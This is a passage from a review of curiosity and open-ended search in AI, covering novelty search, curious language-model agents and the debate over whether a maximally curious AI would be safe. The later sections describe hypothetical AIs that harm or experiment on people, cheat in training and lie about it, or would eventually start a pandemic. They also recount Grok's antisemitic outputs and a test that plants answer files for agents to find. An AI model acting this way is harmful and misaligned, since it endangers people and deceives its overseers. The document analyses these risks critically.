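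*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar pattern in a still more deceptive maze. In 100 runs, rewarding closeness to the goal never solved the maze, and novelty search solved it 48 times. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on earlier generations, solved it 67 times.

### The argument against fixed objectives

Lehman and Stanley use these results to argue that pursuing a fixed objective can keep a search from reaching it. An objective rewards whatever looks closest to the goal. But the stepping stones to an ambitious goal often don't resemble it, so a search that follows the objective discards them. To get out of a Chinese finger trap, for example, you have to push your fingers further in. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful it is as a guide.

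Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this with Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures. Small networks generate the pictures, a user picks the ones they like, and the program produces variations of them. Users can continue from each other's pictures. One such series led to a picture of a skull after 74 generations, and earlier pictures in it looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

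Woolley and Stanley took six pictures from the site and made each one a target for the same evolutionary program, which now selected pictures by their similarity to it. Each generation had ten times as many pictures as the users had, and the program ran for up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
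| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Even the successful runs produced networks with much more structure than the originals, because the program had patched the picture together piece by piece.

Woolley and Stanley argue that the similarity formula did not cause the failures, because it worked in 19 of 20 runs when the program only had to tune a network that already had the right structure. They also argue that a more accurate formula would make things worse, because it would penalise the crescent and the doughnut even more for not looking like a skull.

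A more serious problem is that Woolley and Stanley chose targets that users had already found. Picbreeder reliably produces interesting pictures of some kind, relying on people to recognise them, but that doesn't make any particular picture easy to find again. Woolley and Stanley accept that a person who set out to evolve the skull from scratch would almost certainly fail too. The experiment therefore shows that aiming straight at a target can fail even when a short path to it exists, but not that someone who wants a skull should stop aiming for one.

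Novelty search doesn't need people to judge each result, but somebody has to choose how to measure difference. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that this measure must suit the problem, just as an objective must. They recorded where the robot finished, which helps when the goal is a place. When they recorded only how far it finished from the goal, novelty search solved the harder maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39.

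Novelty search also did badly with two of the outer walls removed, which let the robot wander off into empty space. It succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, hardly better than the 2 successes when robots were rewarded for getting close to the goal. A robot could now count as new by stopping somewhere else outside, without learning anything about getting round walls.

A large space of behaviours isn't always a problem. In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, describing each run with 400 numbers instead of two, and performance hardly changed. They suggest this is because small networks can't produce most of the possible paths, so the search finds simple, regular behaviour first. The problem seems to arise when there is an easy way to keep being different, such as endlessly rearranging silverware.

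Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better than using objectives. AlphaGo, for example, was trained to win, and it succeeded. They suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and an objective to refine it. Another option is to keep using objectives but let the program replace them.

### Programs that invent their own problems

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a program that keeps looking for the simplest problem it can't yet solve. It searches through pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to its problem solver, and accepts the first pair that passes three checks:

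1. The old solver can't do the new task.
2. The changed solver can.
3. The changed solver can still do every earlier task.

The search then starts again, favouring pairs that take little code to describe and little time to check. A new task can also be to do an old one faster or with less memory.

*First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) describes a neural network that moved a small window around a photograph of Lugano. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, it completed 340 tasks, of which 67 were new sequences of movements it had invented and 273 simplified the network. Learning a new skill changed an average of only 2.9 of the network's 1,120 connections, because small changes can disrupt fewer old skills and so take less time to check. The experiments didn't test whether these skills would help with tasks that people set.

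PowerPlay's tasks can be new and solvable but still pointless. In another of these experiments, each new task was to make the network reverse its label for some point in a square. The network learned an increasingly intricate boundary between the two labels, but the labels didn't mean anything. Schmidhuber argues that limited memory would stop the program from inventing trivial tasks forever, because once its memory is full, it has to reuse old code to solve new tasks. Reusing code makes the solver more economical, but it doesn't make the tasks more worthwhile.

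Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolve problems and solvers together. Each problem is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, and each course has its own neural network to control the walker. POET repeats three steps:

1. It makes slightly altered copies of existing courses, and keeps those that look neither too easy nor too hard.
2. It trains each network on its own course.
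3. It tries networks on each other's courses, and moves one across if it does better there.

Minimal criterion coevolution, a method older than POET, kept a new maze only if some current solver could already solve it. POET also keeps courses that nothing can solve yet if training seems likely to help.

Starting from flat ground, POET produced and solved courses with gaps, stumps and rough terrain. Training a network from scratch on the hardest courses failed, and so did training it on a series of courses that gradually led up to them. Moving networks between courses was essential, which supports the argument about stepping stones. But POET does use objectives, since it trains each network to do well on its own course. Its success seems to depend on having many objectives at once and being able to switch between them.

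Much of the work since 2025 relies on language models to invent new things. OMNI-EPIC uses them to write simulated worlds, while AlphaEvolve (2025) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2026) use them to rewrite programs. Momennejad and Raileanu object that such systems collect finished skills and code without breaking them down into a small set of reusable parts. They propose training a network to predict the next building block in a solution, as language models predict the next word. The network could then practise in imagined variants of worlds it has mastered and keep only the parts that work across many of these variants.

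### Whether the novelty runs out

Most of these systems eventually run out of new things to find. Once novelty search has covered a maze, it can only find slightly different end points, which Lehman and Stanley themselves call underwhelming. POET can continue only until its walkers can cross every kind of terrain its settings can describe. *Enhanced POET* (2020) aimed to remove such limits, and acknowledged that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Schmidhuber expects new tasks to become harder and harder for PowerPlay to invent.

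The same thing happened at a much larger scale with AdA, an agent that learned to play games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its behaviour stopped becoming more novel after about a month of training, according to Hughes and colleagues. They think the network and the number of tasks would both have to keep growing for the novelty to last, because increasing them let AdA handle a wider range of situations.

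In Tierra, a simulation of evolution, programs that copied themselves competed for a computer's resources, and some became parasites while others became immune to them. Lehman and Stanley report that Tierra and its successors all struggled to keep producing new things. One successor, Geb, passed a formal test of open-endedness but still didn't seem to approach the diversity of nature.

We could use the definition by Hughes and colleagues to check whether a system is running out of novelty. We can train a model to predict the system's output, then freeze one copy and let another keep learning. If the frozen copy's errors stop rising, the output is no longer getting more novel, and the system may need a richer world. If those errors keep rising but further training no longer helps the other copy predict, the system has become too hard for that model to follow, though a more capable one might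 still learn from it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that people or language models could also judge novelty and learnability directly.

No such check can show that a system will stay inventive forever. AdA, for example, would have passed during its first few weeks. A proof can settle the question for a very simple environment like the row of switches. For evolution, we have only the record so far, though it covers billions of years.

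## Whether today's language-model agents are curious

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and reads the results. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that few such agents should be called curious, though developers often describe them that way.

A language model turns its input text, called the context, into probabilities for the next word. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, and the weights normally stay fixed afterwards. An agent can still vary its behaviour by sampling more randomly, generating many answers and keeping the best, or looking up documents. These methods change how the agent samples from the model or what the context contains, but not the weights. Amayuelas and colleagues argue from this that such an agent explores stochastically, and that a curious one would also have to get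 better at predicting the world.

### Five commitments

They list five things a curious agent must do, which they call commitments:

1. **Predict the environment.** The agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions, not just what it will write next itself.
2. **Update from interaction.** Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes, not because of earlier training or a document it looked up.
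3. **Act to learn.** It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. **Retain the improvement.** What it has learned can still guide its actions after the observations have dropped out of the context.
5. **Choose what to investigate.** It decides for itself what is worth predicting.

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject that somebody else chose. The fifth is needed only for open-ended curiosity.

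For example, suppose two agents study a new material. The first thinks up many hypotheses, tests them in no particular order, and adds each failure to its context. The second keeps a few rival hypotheses, works out what each predicts for the experiments it could run, and runs the most informative experiment. It then revises its hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment. Both agents interact with the world and remember what happened, but only the second is curious in this sense.

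Amayuelas and colleagues also suggest tests for agents whose inner workings are hard to read. Experimenters can ask the agent for a prediction before each action and score it. They can check whether the agent's errors on fresh cases fall more than those of a control agent that didn't see the same observations. To test retention, they can clear the context but keep the agent's stored notes. The agent should stay accurate after this, but not after a second reset that also erases the notes. The test described at the start, in which an agent chooses between equally useful actions, checks whether it acts to learn. There is no test yet for choosing what to investigate. An agent that nobody has tested may still be curious, but its curiosity hasn't been demonstrated.

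### Systems that meet some of them

Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, writes code for each skill it masters and reuses the code later, which is learning in the ordinary sense. But Amayuelas and colleagues point out that no part of Voyager predicts what will happen and scores the prediction, so it can't choose actions to get better at predicting.

They object that people choose the problems for The AI Scientist, which generates and tests research hypotheses, and for AlphaEvolve. These systems set their own subgoals, but they don't decide which field to study or which score to improve. This counts only against the systems having open-ended curiosity. A doctoral student working on a supervisor's problem would fail the same requirement, but we wouldn't usually say the student lacks curiosity.

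Some other systems choose actions according to what they expect to learn. WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment responds and, without any outside reward, looks for observations that they predict badly. Rewarding prediction error worked best, while a version that rewarded learning progress did worse because of problems estimating that progress. SENSEI trains a separate model of its world and seeks out situations where that model is uncertain, so its discoveries are stored in the model's weights.

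AutoDiscovery looks for surprising results in existing data. It prompts a language model to rate its belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment, and rewards large changes. Amayuelas and colleagues think it comes closest to open-ended curiosity, because nobody gives it a research question. But people still supply the datasets, and the system stores results in a search tree instead of updating a model. WorldLLM and SENSEI are more restricted, because people specify the kinds of hypothesis WorldLLM can consider and fix SENSEI's criteria for what is interesting before it starts.

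### Learning within the context

One reply is that language models do learn while they work. If the context contains twenty examples of an unfamiliar rule, a model will usually predict the twenty-first better than the first. Some researchers interpret this in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that it could meet the first two commitments but deny that it meets the next two, because the model doesn't choose its actions to learn from them, and the learning disappears when the observations leave the context.

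They answer two other objections in a similar way. Running a command and reading the output is real interaction with the world, but the agent may not predict any better afterwards. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, but usually before the agent is deployed, so it doesn't help the agent revise its beliefs about what it has just seen.

The fixed weights seem less important than this argument suggests. A learning algorithm is also a fixed program applied to changing data, and WorldLLM counts as an example of curiosity although its language model never changes. Curiosity depends on whether the whole agent looks for better predictions and keeps them, wherever it stores them. Small changes to an agent's routine can also make a big difference. *Exploring exploration with foundation agents in interactive environments* reports that recent models struggled to improve over repeated trials of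 a game with hidden rules, but improved when prompted to summarise their observations at regular intervals.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, asked whether in-context learning could supply the reward for a curious agent. They first trained a small sequence model to predict the results of random actions in many versions of an environment, and then froze it. Next they trained a separate policy to choose actions, using a reward calculated from the frozen model's predictions. The reward for an observation sₜ is the amount by which it helps the model predict everything that follows:

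rₜ = Σ [log ρ(sₖ | history) − log ρ(sₖ | history without sₜ)], summed over all later steps k

Here ρ is the probability that the frozen model assigns. Ideally, this reward would equal the expected information gain about the environment's rules, but they proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions can always do so.

For example, suppose pressing a button turns a light on or off at random, waiting leaves the light as it is, and the agent already knows both rules. The agent presses the button, looks at the light, and waits. Because it saw the light after the press, it can predict exactly how the light will look one step later, when otherwise it would have to guess. The observation therefore earns 1 bit of reward, although the agent learned nothing about how the light works. The agent could keep earning reward by pressing and waiting forever, which is another form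 of the noisy-TV problem.

The problem disappears if an action's result doesn't depend on earlier actions. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, for example, the feedback depends on the current guess and the secret code, not on earlier guesses. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that in such environments the average reward never exceeds the information gain, and approaches it as the sequence of observations gets longer.

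The three test tasks were playing Mastermind, playing a game about how potions transform stones, and estimating an unknown function from measurements that were noisier in some places than others. When there was noise, policies trained to seek surprise did worse than random choices on all three tasks. Policies trained on the new reward did well, and on the function task they matched policies trained directly on the test score.

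In-context learning can measure progress well enough to drive curiosity, at least in simple settings. But the policy became curious only because the researchers trained it on that measure. The condition is also a serious restriction for agents that do practical work, because their actions can change the results of later ones, unlike guesses in Mastermind. For example, if a coding agent deletes a file, its next command may return something different.

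### What curiosity bonuses in training reward

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model may then settle too early on a few ways of solving them. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to prevent this with a curiosity bonus for answers that the model itself found improbable. For an answer of T words or word fragments o₁ to o_T, the bonus is based on

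B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | question and earlier words)

where π is the probability the model gave to each word.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with a bonus of 0.1 for a predictable answer and 0.3 for an unusual one. Correct answers then earn 1.1 if predictable and 1.3 if unusual, while wrong answers earn −0.9 and −0.7. The model gains most from an unusual correct answer and loses most from a predictable wrong one. A cap keeps the bonus small enough that an unusual wrong answer can't earn more than a correct one.

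With this bonus, the small model Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 50.6% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 48.2% without it. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, its score rose from about 21% to 23.5%. The bonus worked best when the researchers kept it strong early in training and then removed it. When they never reduced it, the average was 48.2%, the same as without the bonus. Curiosity here is a temporary means to better answers, like the exploration bonus for untried levers.

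Amayuelas and colleagues object that this bonus measures how unusual the model's own output is, not whether the model is learning about the world. That fairly describes the bonus for improbable answers, but Dai and colleagues also tried another bonus. It uses several estimates of the reward that a partly written answer will earn, and it is larger when the estimates differ more. Because these estimates predict the result of an outside check, this bonus comes closer to the first commitment. With sixteen estimates, it raised the average from 46.5% to 48.6%. But neither bonus applies when people use the finished model, so an agent built on that model would be curious only if some habit from training remained.

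### Answers that agents found and ignored

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested what agents do with a useful discovery they weren't looking for. They planted a complete solution in each agent's environment and recorded whether the agent came across it and, if so, whether the agent then opened, ran or otherwise referred to it in a command.

Two of the benchmarks were Terminal-Bench, which has command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, which has real software bugs to fix. In both, the planted solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the working folder. The third was AppWorld, which has everyday tasks such as sending messages. Its help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained on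 tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. The table gives the percentage of all runs in which each agent found the solution, followed by the percentage in which it used it.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81 / 37 | 79 / 50 | 80 / 50 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98 / 17 | 53 / 6 | 94 / 15 |
| AppWorld | 98 / 0.5 | 100 / 0.3 | 91 / 6 |

On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and Command A Reasoning used the solution in over 60% of the runs in which they found it. In one AppWorld run, by contrast, gpt-oss-120b had to message some friends. It listed the available apps in its reasoning, including "solution", but went straight to the phone app.

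The agents may have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what the agents wrote after finding a solution they didn't use. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in 50% of these runs, mentioned it and moved on in 45%, and wrote that it preferred its own approach in 5%. On SWE-Bench, over 96% of the runs contained no mention of it. No agent wrote that it suspected a trap, but the classification had no category for avoiding cheating, so it could have missed some cases.

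Other results also make caution an unlikely explanation for most runs. Changing the file's name to `README.md` on Terminal-Bench made almost no difference. Allowing gpt-oss-120b more reasoning raised its use of the solution from 11% to 37%, though a cautious agent should have had more time to think of objections. When the agent was sent a message at the moment of discovery asking whether anything it had seen could be relevant, the figure rose to 53%. The agent could use the solution, but often didn't stop to consider it. The standard Terminal-Bench prompt already included an instruction to investigate every file the agent found, so some of these failures were also failures to follow instructions.

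Ignoring the solution looks like a lack of instrumental curiosity, because an agent that cared only about finishing its task should have looked at it. A perfect score on this test therefore wouldn't show that an agent wanted knowledge for its own sake. The agents may have learned a habit that usually works, since ordinary tasks rarely come with the answer. Giving gpt-oss-120b a file-editing tool on SWE-Bench reduced its use of the solution from 17% to 11%, but it solved more tasks, 51% instead of 47%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that training teaches agents to look for what they expect and ignore the rest. Their three attempts to train the habit away failed.

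All three models are much less capable than the strongest ones of late 2026, and the sensitivity to reasoning effort suggests that newer models could behave differently.

### Exploring a game

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared models with people on the game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover new ones. The game has 720 elements, but only about 1.3% of possible pairs produce anything. People discovered an average of 42 elements in 500 attempts. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, discovered 177. GPT-4o discovered 35, and two versions of Llama 3.1 discovered 25 and 9.

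One strategy for choosing pairs is to try elements that haven't been used much, as the upper confidence bound does with levers. Another, which the researchers call empowerment, is to favour elements likely to lead to many further combinations. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. GPT-4o and the Llama models relied almost entirely on the first strategy, while people used both and o1 gave empowerment even more weight than people did. Sampling more randomly made the weaker models repeat themselves less, but most of the new pairs they tried produced nothing. This supports the claim that more random sampling is a poor substitute for curiosity.

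The title comes from an analysis of the larger Llama model, which processes text in a series of layers. Signals related to its choices and to how little it had used an element were strongest in the first two layers, while the signal for empowerment was strongest in layer 72. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model chooses before it has computed which elements are promising. Removing the late signal made the model use empowerment less, but strengthening it didn't improve performance, so the evidence that bad timing causes the problem is limited. Pan and colleagues also report that a DeepSeek reasoning model, added in the version published at the NeurIPS conference, repeatedly went over combinations and past attempts before choosing. Lists of the game's recipes are easy to find online, so memorised recipes may explain part of o1's success.

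Several tests also suggest that exploration remains a weakness. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) gave agents tasks in *Minecraft* that required them to discover something and then apply it, and the best succeeded only 26% of the time. Most models struggled mainly to apply what they knew, but the strongest increasingly struggled to identify what they didn't know. *OpenGameEval* (2026) tested 13 models on 84 game-development tasks and found that an agent's way of exploring predicted whether it succeeded. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents working in groups often didn't probe what the others could do, and did better when the researchers added a procedure for choosing which agent to try.

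Builders can also design exploration into the agent. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that writes a program to model the game it is playing, and uses the model's errors to decide what to explore. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to work out the rules themselves, the agent completed more games than the systems it was compared with.

### Agents with nothing to do

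In all of these games, somebody gave the agent a goal. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours each, without a task or a score. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, they reset the island and cleared the agent's context, but kept its notes.

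The agents climbed hills, built towers, invented versions of basketball and bowling, and ran experiments. One noticed that a block flew unusually high if it threw the block while jumping. It guessed that the block inherited the agent's speed, predicted that a block thrown while falling wouldn't go as high, and confirmed this. Six agents discovered the jumping throw, which the researchers hadn't known was possible.

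The agents also learned things they could use later. The researchers gave them new goals and compared them with thirteen agents that had never seen the island. When asked to put as many objects as possible on the highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 and the newcomers 3.5. When asked to build five-block towers, eight experienced agents and two newcomers built more than two. Building more than two required extra cubes, which an agent could make by throwing the rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two.

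This is close to the proposed test for retaining an improvement, although it measured task success instead of prediction accuracy. The notes could also preserve mistakes. One agent recorded that jumping was useless for climbing, advised itself not to waste time on it, and never reached a raised platform in thirty hours.

It is less clear that the agents acted in order to learn. The experiment with falling throws looks like a good example, but there was no curiosity signal for the researchers to switch off, so they couldn't run the full test. Some of the variety was also shallow. In each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, the agent that never climbed checked its list of earlier figures and then drew a new one, but each was only another arrangement of the same cubes.

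The setup encouraged activity too. The agents' instructions described them as curious and easily bored, and whenever one stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted. Five more Opus 4.7 agents did a similar range of things without the description, so it doesn't seem necessary for that model. But five agents based on GPT-5.5 and five based on Kimi K2.6 did much less, even with the description. Cloos and colleagues also found that without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

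## Whether a maximally curious AI would be safe for people

Unlike the agents on the island, a superintelligence could do a great deal of harm, but some people think that strong curiosity would make it safe. Elon Musk gave this as the safety plan for xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023.

### Musk's argument

Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reported a talk in which Musk described the safest AI as "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He thought a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than its absence, since all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system are probably less interesting than people. We can write his argument as three premises and a conclusion:

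1. Engineers can build an AI that seeks understanding above all else.
2. Such an AI will find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them.
3. It will preserve what it finds interesting.
4. Therefore, such an AI would be good for people.

Musk preferred making an AI maximally curious to programming it with moral rules, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good could easily become the opposite.

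Musk has since repeated the argument in modified form. In December 2025, according to Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025), he named truth, beauty and curiosity as the three most important things for AI. In February 2026, in Patel's interview *Elon Musk*, he said that trying to understand the universe means wanting to increase the "scope and scale of consciousness", where scope means how many types of consciousness there are. He didn't expect people to stay in control of something much more intelligent than they are, and he didn't promise that an AI would stick to its mission.

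In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive. The new goal does make people less important, because machines, if they can be conscious, could provide nearly all of the scale of consciousness and most of its scope.

Musk's most recent statement comes from a podcast with his biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026. According to TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese digest of the interview, he again called truth-seeking and curiosity essential to safety, and said that a curious AI would want to foster humanity to see what it becomes. But when Isaacson asked whether we would end up taking orders from machines, Musk answered that a superintelligence probably wouldn't care about us and might treat us as we treat chimpanzees in the jungle, which we mostly leave alone. An AI that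 didn't care about us would seem to have little reason to foster us.

### Whether engineers could build it

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), argues that nobody knows how to give an AI the goal of maximal curiosity. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose an AI earns rewards for acting curious, and learns to uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune. It might have learned to want knowledge in our sense, or to want certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system. The easiest way to get that certainty is to empty the solar system. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might stop people from having children, because children would give it more to keep track of.

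Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection in their online resource *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, using xAI's chatbot Grok as evidence. After xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well supported, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that Grok had been too eager to please. The episode shows that an instruction to tell unpopular truths can have very different results from those its writers wanted. It is weaker evidence about training an AI to be curious, because xAI wasn't trying to do that with the instruction.

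When Patel asked how xAI would stop its models from cheating in training, Musk proposed building tools for looking inside an AI, so that engineers could trace a mistake or an attempted deception to its origin. He also proposed testing AIs against reality, because nobody can get around the laws of physics. Patel replied that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. For example, a working engine is good evidence that its designer understands engines, but not of why the designer wanted to understand them.

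Alexander also thinks curiosity is a worse goal than obedience. Companies can practise making AIs follow orders now, because obedient AIs are useful for office work, but it isn't clear what work a maximally curious AI would do. If people later asked it to help make AI safe, it might study insects instead. People could also tell an obedient AI to be curious and later tell it to stop, but they couldn't change the goal of a maximally curious one. Obedience does give a lot of power to whoever gives the orders, which Musk wanted to avoid. Alexander replies that Musk would still be choosing the goal of a curious AI, and couldn't change it later.

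Alexander points out that the worry about an AI flipping into its opposite applies equally to curiosity. A curious AI that flipped would prefer moon dust to cities.

### More interesting than what?

People are probably more interesting than rocks by most of researchers' proposed definitions. But an AI that could rearrange the Earth would have options besides people and rocks. Patel objected that people may be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Alexander asked whether, after a thousand years of studying humans, the AI might find intelligent lizard-people more appealing.

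Musk replied that getting rid of humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all copies of ones the AI already had, and that the AI would lose all the information associated with humanity. The Earth has only about three millionths of the mass of the solar system, so he is right that the AI would give up little material by sparing it. But he assumes that the extra robots would be identical. Patel suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds, which a curious AI would have a reason to do.

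The outcome also depends on how the AI measures interest. Random noise scores higher than people on some measures of complexity, and an AI rewarded for compression might prefer Yudkowsky's encrypted streams. Alexander imagines an AI for which the least predictable thing about us is how our fingerprints form. It might grow a trillion fingers in vats and ignore our food and culture.

### Being interesting and being treated well

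An AI that found people more interesting than anything it could replace them with might still treat them badly. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. Scientists have also built colonies of happy rats to see what would happen, but they went back to less pleasant experiments once they had found out.

A maximally curious AI could study people in ways that harm them. It could keep half of humanity happy and make the other half suffer as a control group. It could confine people in tanks and poke them to see how they respond. It could dissect a few thousand, work out the basic principles, and run simulations instead of keeping the rest alive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths, so an AI that cared about truth above all would use the resources that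 keep them alive to produce truths more efficiently.

Curiosity gives an AI one reason to leave people alone, because interfering with them would change what it is trying to observe. A biologist who wants to know how wild chimpanzees behave doesn't move them to a laboratory. But the biologist might not treat a sick chimpanzee either, and an AI that watched us this way would have no reason to cure our diseases.

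An AI could often learn more by experimenting than by watching. For example, if poor people in a city are often ill, poverty may cause illness or illness may cause poverty, and making some healthy people poor would help show which. Other values, laws and ethics committees stop curious human researchers from doing this. An AI that sought understanding above all else would, by definition, have no other value strong enough to stop it.

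To conclude that an AI that preserves people would also be good for them, we therefore have to assume that the best way to satisfy its curiosity also gives the people it studies a good life. Musk's comparison with chimpanzees doesn't support this assumption. People do leave many chimpanzees in the jungle, but chimpanzees are endangered because people want their land, and laboratories used them for medical experiments because they are so much like us.

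### What an archive would miss

The best defence of Musk's view is that a living civilisation keeps creating things that nobody has recorded. Even if an AI scanned every book and every brain, the scan wouldn't include the music people will write over the next century.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI learns 100 units from studying people in the first year and half as much in each later year. It could learn 5 units a year by using the same land and energy for something else. It learns 6.25 units from people in the fifth year and about 3 in the sixth, so after five years it has a reason to replace them. Now suppose people also invent enough new things for it to learn another 6 units from them every year. It then always learns more from people than from the alternative, and keeps them indefinitely.

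The defence therefore holds only if studying people keeps surprising the AI more than anything else it could do with the same resources. That seems unlikely for the AI Musk has in mind, which would be a million times more intelligent than us. It might predict most of what we do, or learn just as much from simulated people. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone, run simulations until it lost interest, and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

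However, a simulation would show only what people might do, not what the actual people on Earth will do. An AI that wanted to know how our own history turns out would have to let it continue. But general curiosity doesn't include this wish, so someone would have to add it, and they could just as well add a wish for people to live well.

The other part of the defence is that curiosity avoids imposing one culture's morality on everyone. Alexander is very sympathetic to this. He thinks giving AIs exactly our current values could permanently end moral progress, as it would have if someone had done the same when most people accepted slavery. He would eventually like an AI that could notice contradictions in its moral principles and improve them, as people did.

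This is a good reason not to fix every moral question in advance, but it doesn't justify leaving morality out. Nearly every culture condemns torturing people to see what happens, so an AI that did it would not be neutral between cultures. Making an AI curious also doesn't avoid choosing whose values to use, since somebody has to decide what counts as interesting. Alexander concludes that wanting to understand the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, but that it can't be the whole safety plan.

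### Exploring a world with traps

An AI that wished people well could still harm them by accident while it explored. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about when such accidents become unavoidable. The agents they studied are designed to seek reward rather than knowledge, but they have to explore to find that reward.

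At each step, the agent chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Let V(h) be the expected future reward of the agent's policy after a history h, discounted and then rescaled so that a reward of 1 at every future step is worth 1. Let V\*(h) be the same figure for the best possible policy from that point on. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

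V\*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1, where hₜ is the history up to step t. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to 0, which allows it to keep making big mistakes as long as they become rare.

This requirement may sound modest, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. An agent that has fallen into a pit with no way out counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

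The theorem assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly the maximum reward forever. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any event E will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. E is accessible as long as the agent keeps getting into some recognisable situation in which a plan of fixed length has at least a fixed chance, ε, of causing E.

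If E is the agent's destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or eventually has no opportunity to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. They compare it to taking away patients' pens in a psychiatric hospital.

The first of the proof's two steps shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose the agent often passes an unlabelled button but presses it only seven times in its whole existence. Imagine a second world that is identical until the eighth press, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never presses the button an eighth time, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and acts the same way in both. In the second world, it is therefore always one press away from a value of 1 but always gets less.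 Because this gap never closes, the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in both. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of presses and, with a little more work, to plans that take several steps.

The second step is a probability calculation. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after a hundred presses, about 0.004% after a thousand, and zero over infinitely many. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem covers only opportunities that keep coming up in a positive fraction of steps.

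One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life, but he thought flying was very unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump.

One way to build such an agent is to make it curious. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq meets the strong standard because its curiosity distracts it from collecting rewards.

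The theorem is also worrying for people other than the agent's owner, because E can be any event that the agent's history would reveal, such as a pandemic. If an asymptotically optimal agent kept getting access to equipment that might start a pandemic, it would eventually start one unless it lost that access, possibly by being destroyed.

### What the theorem leaves out

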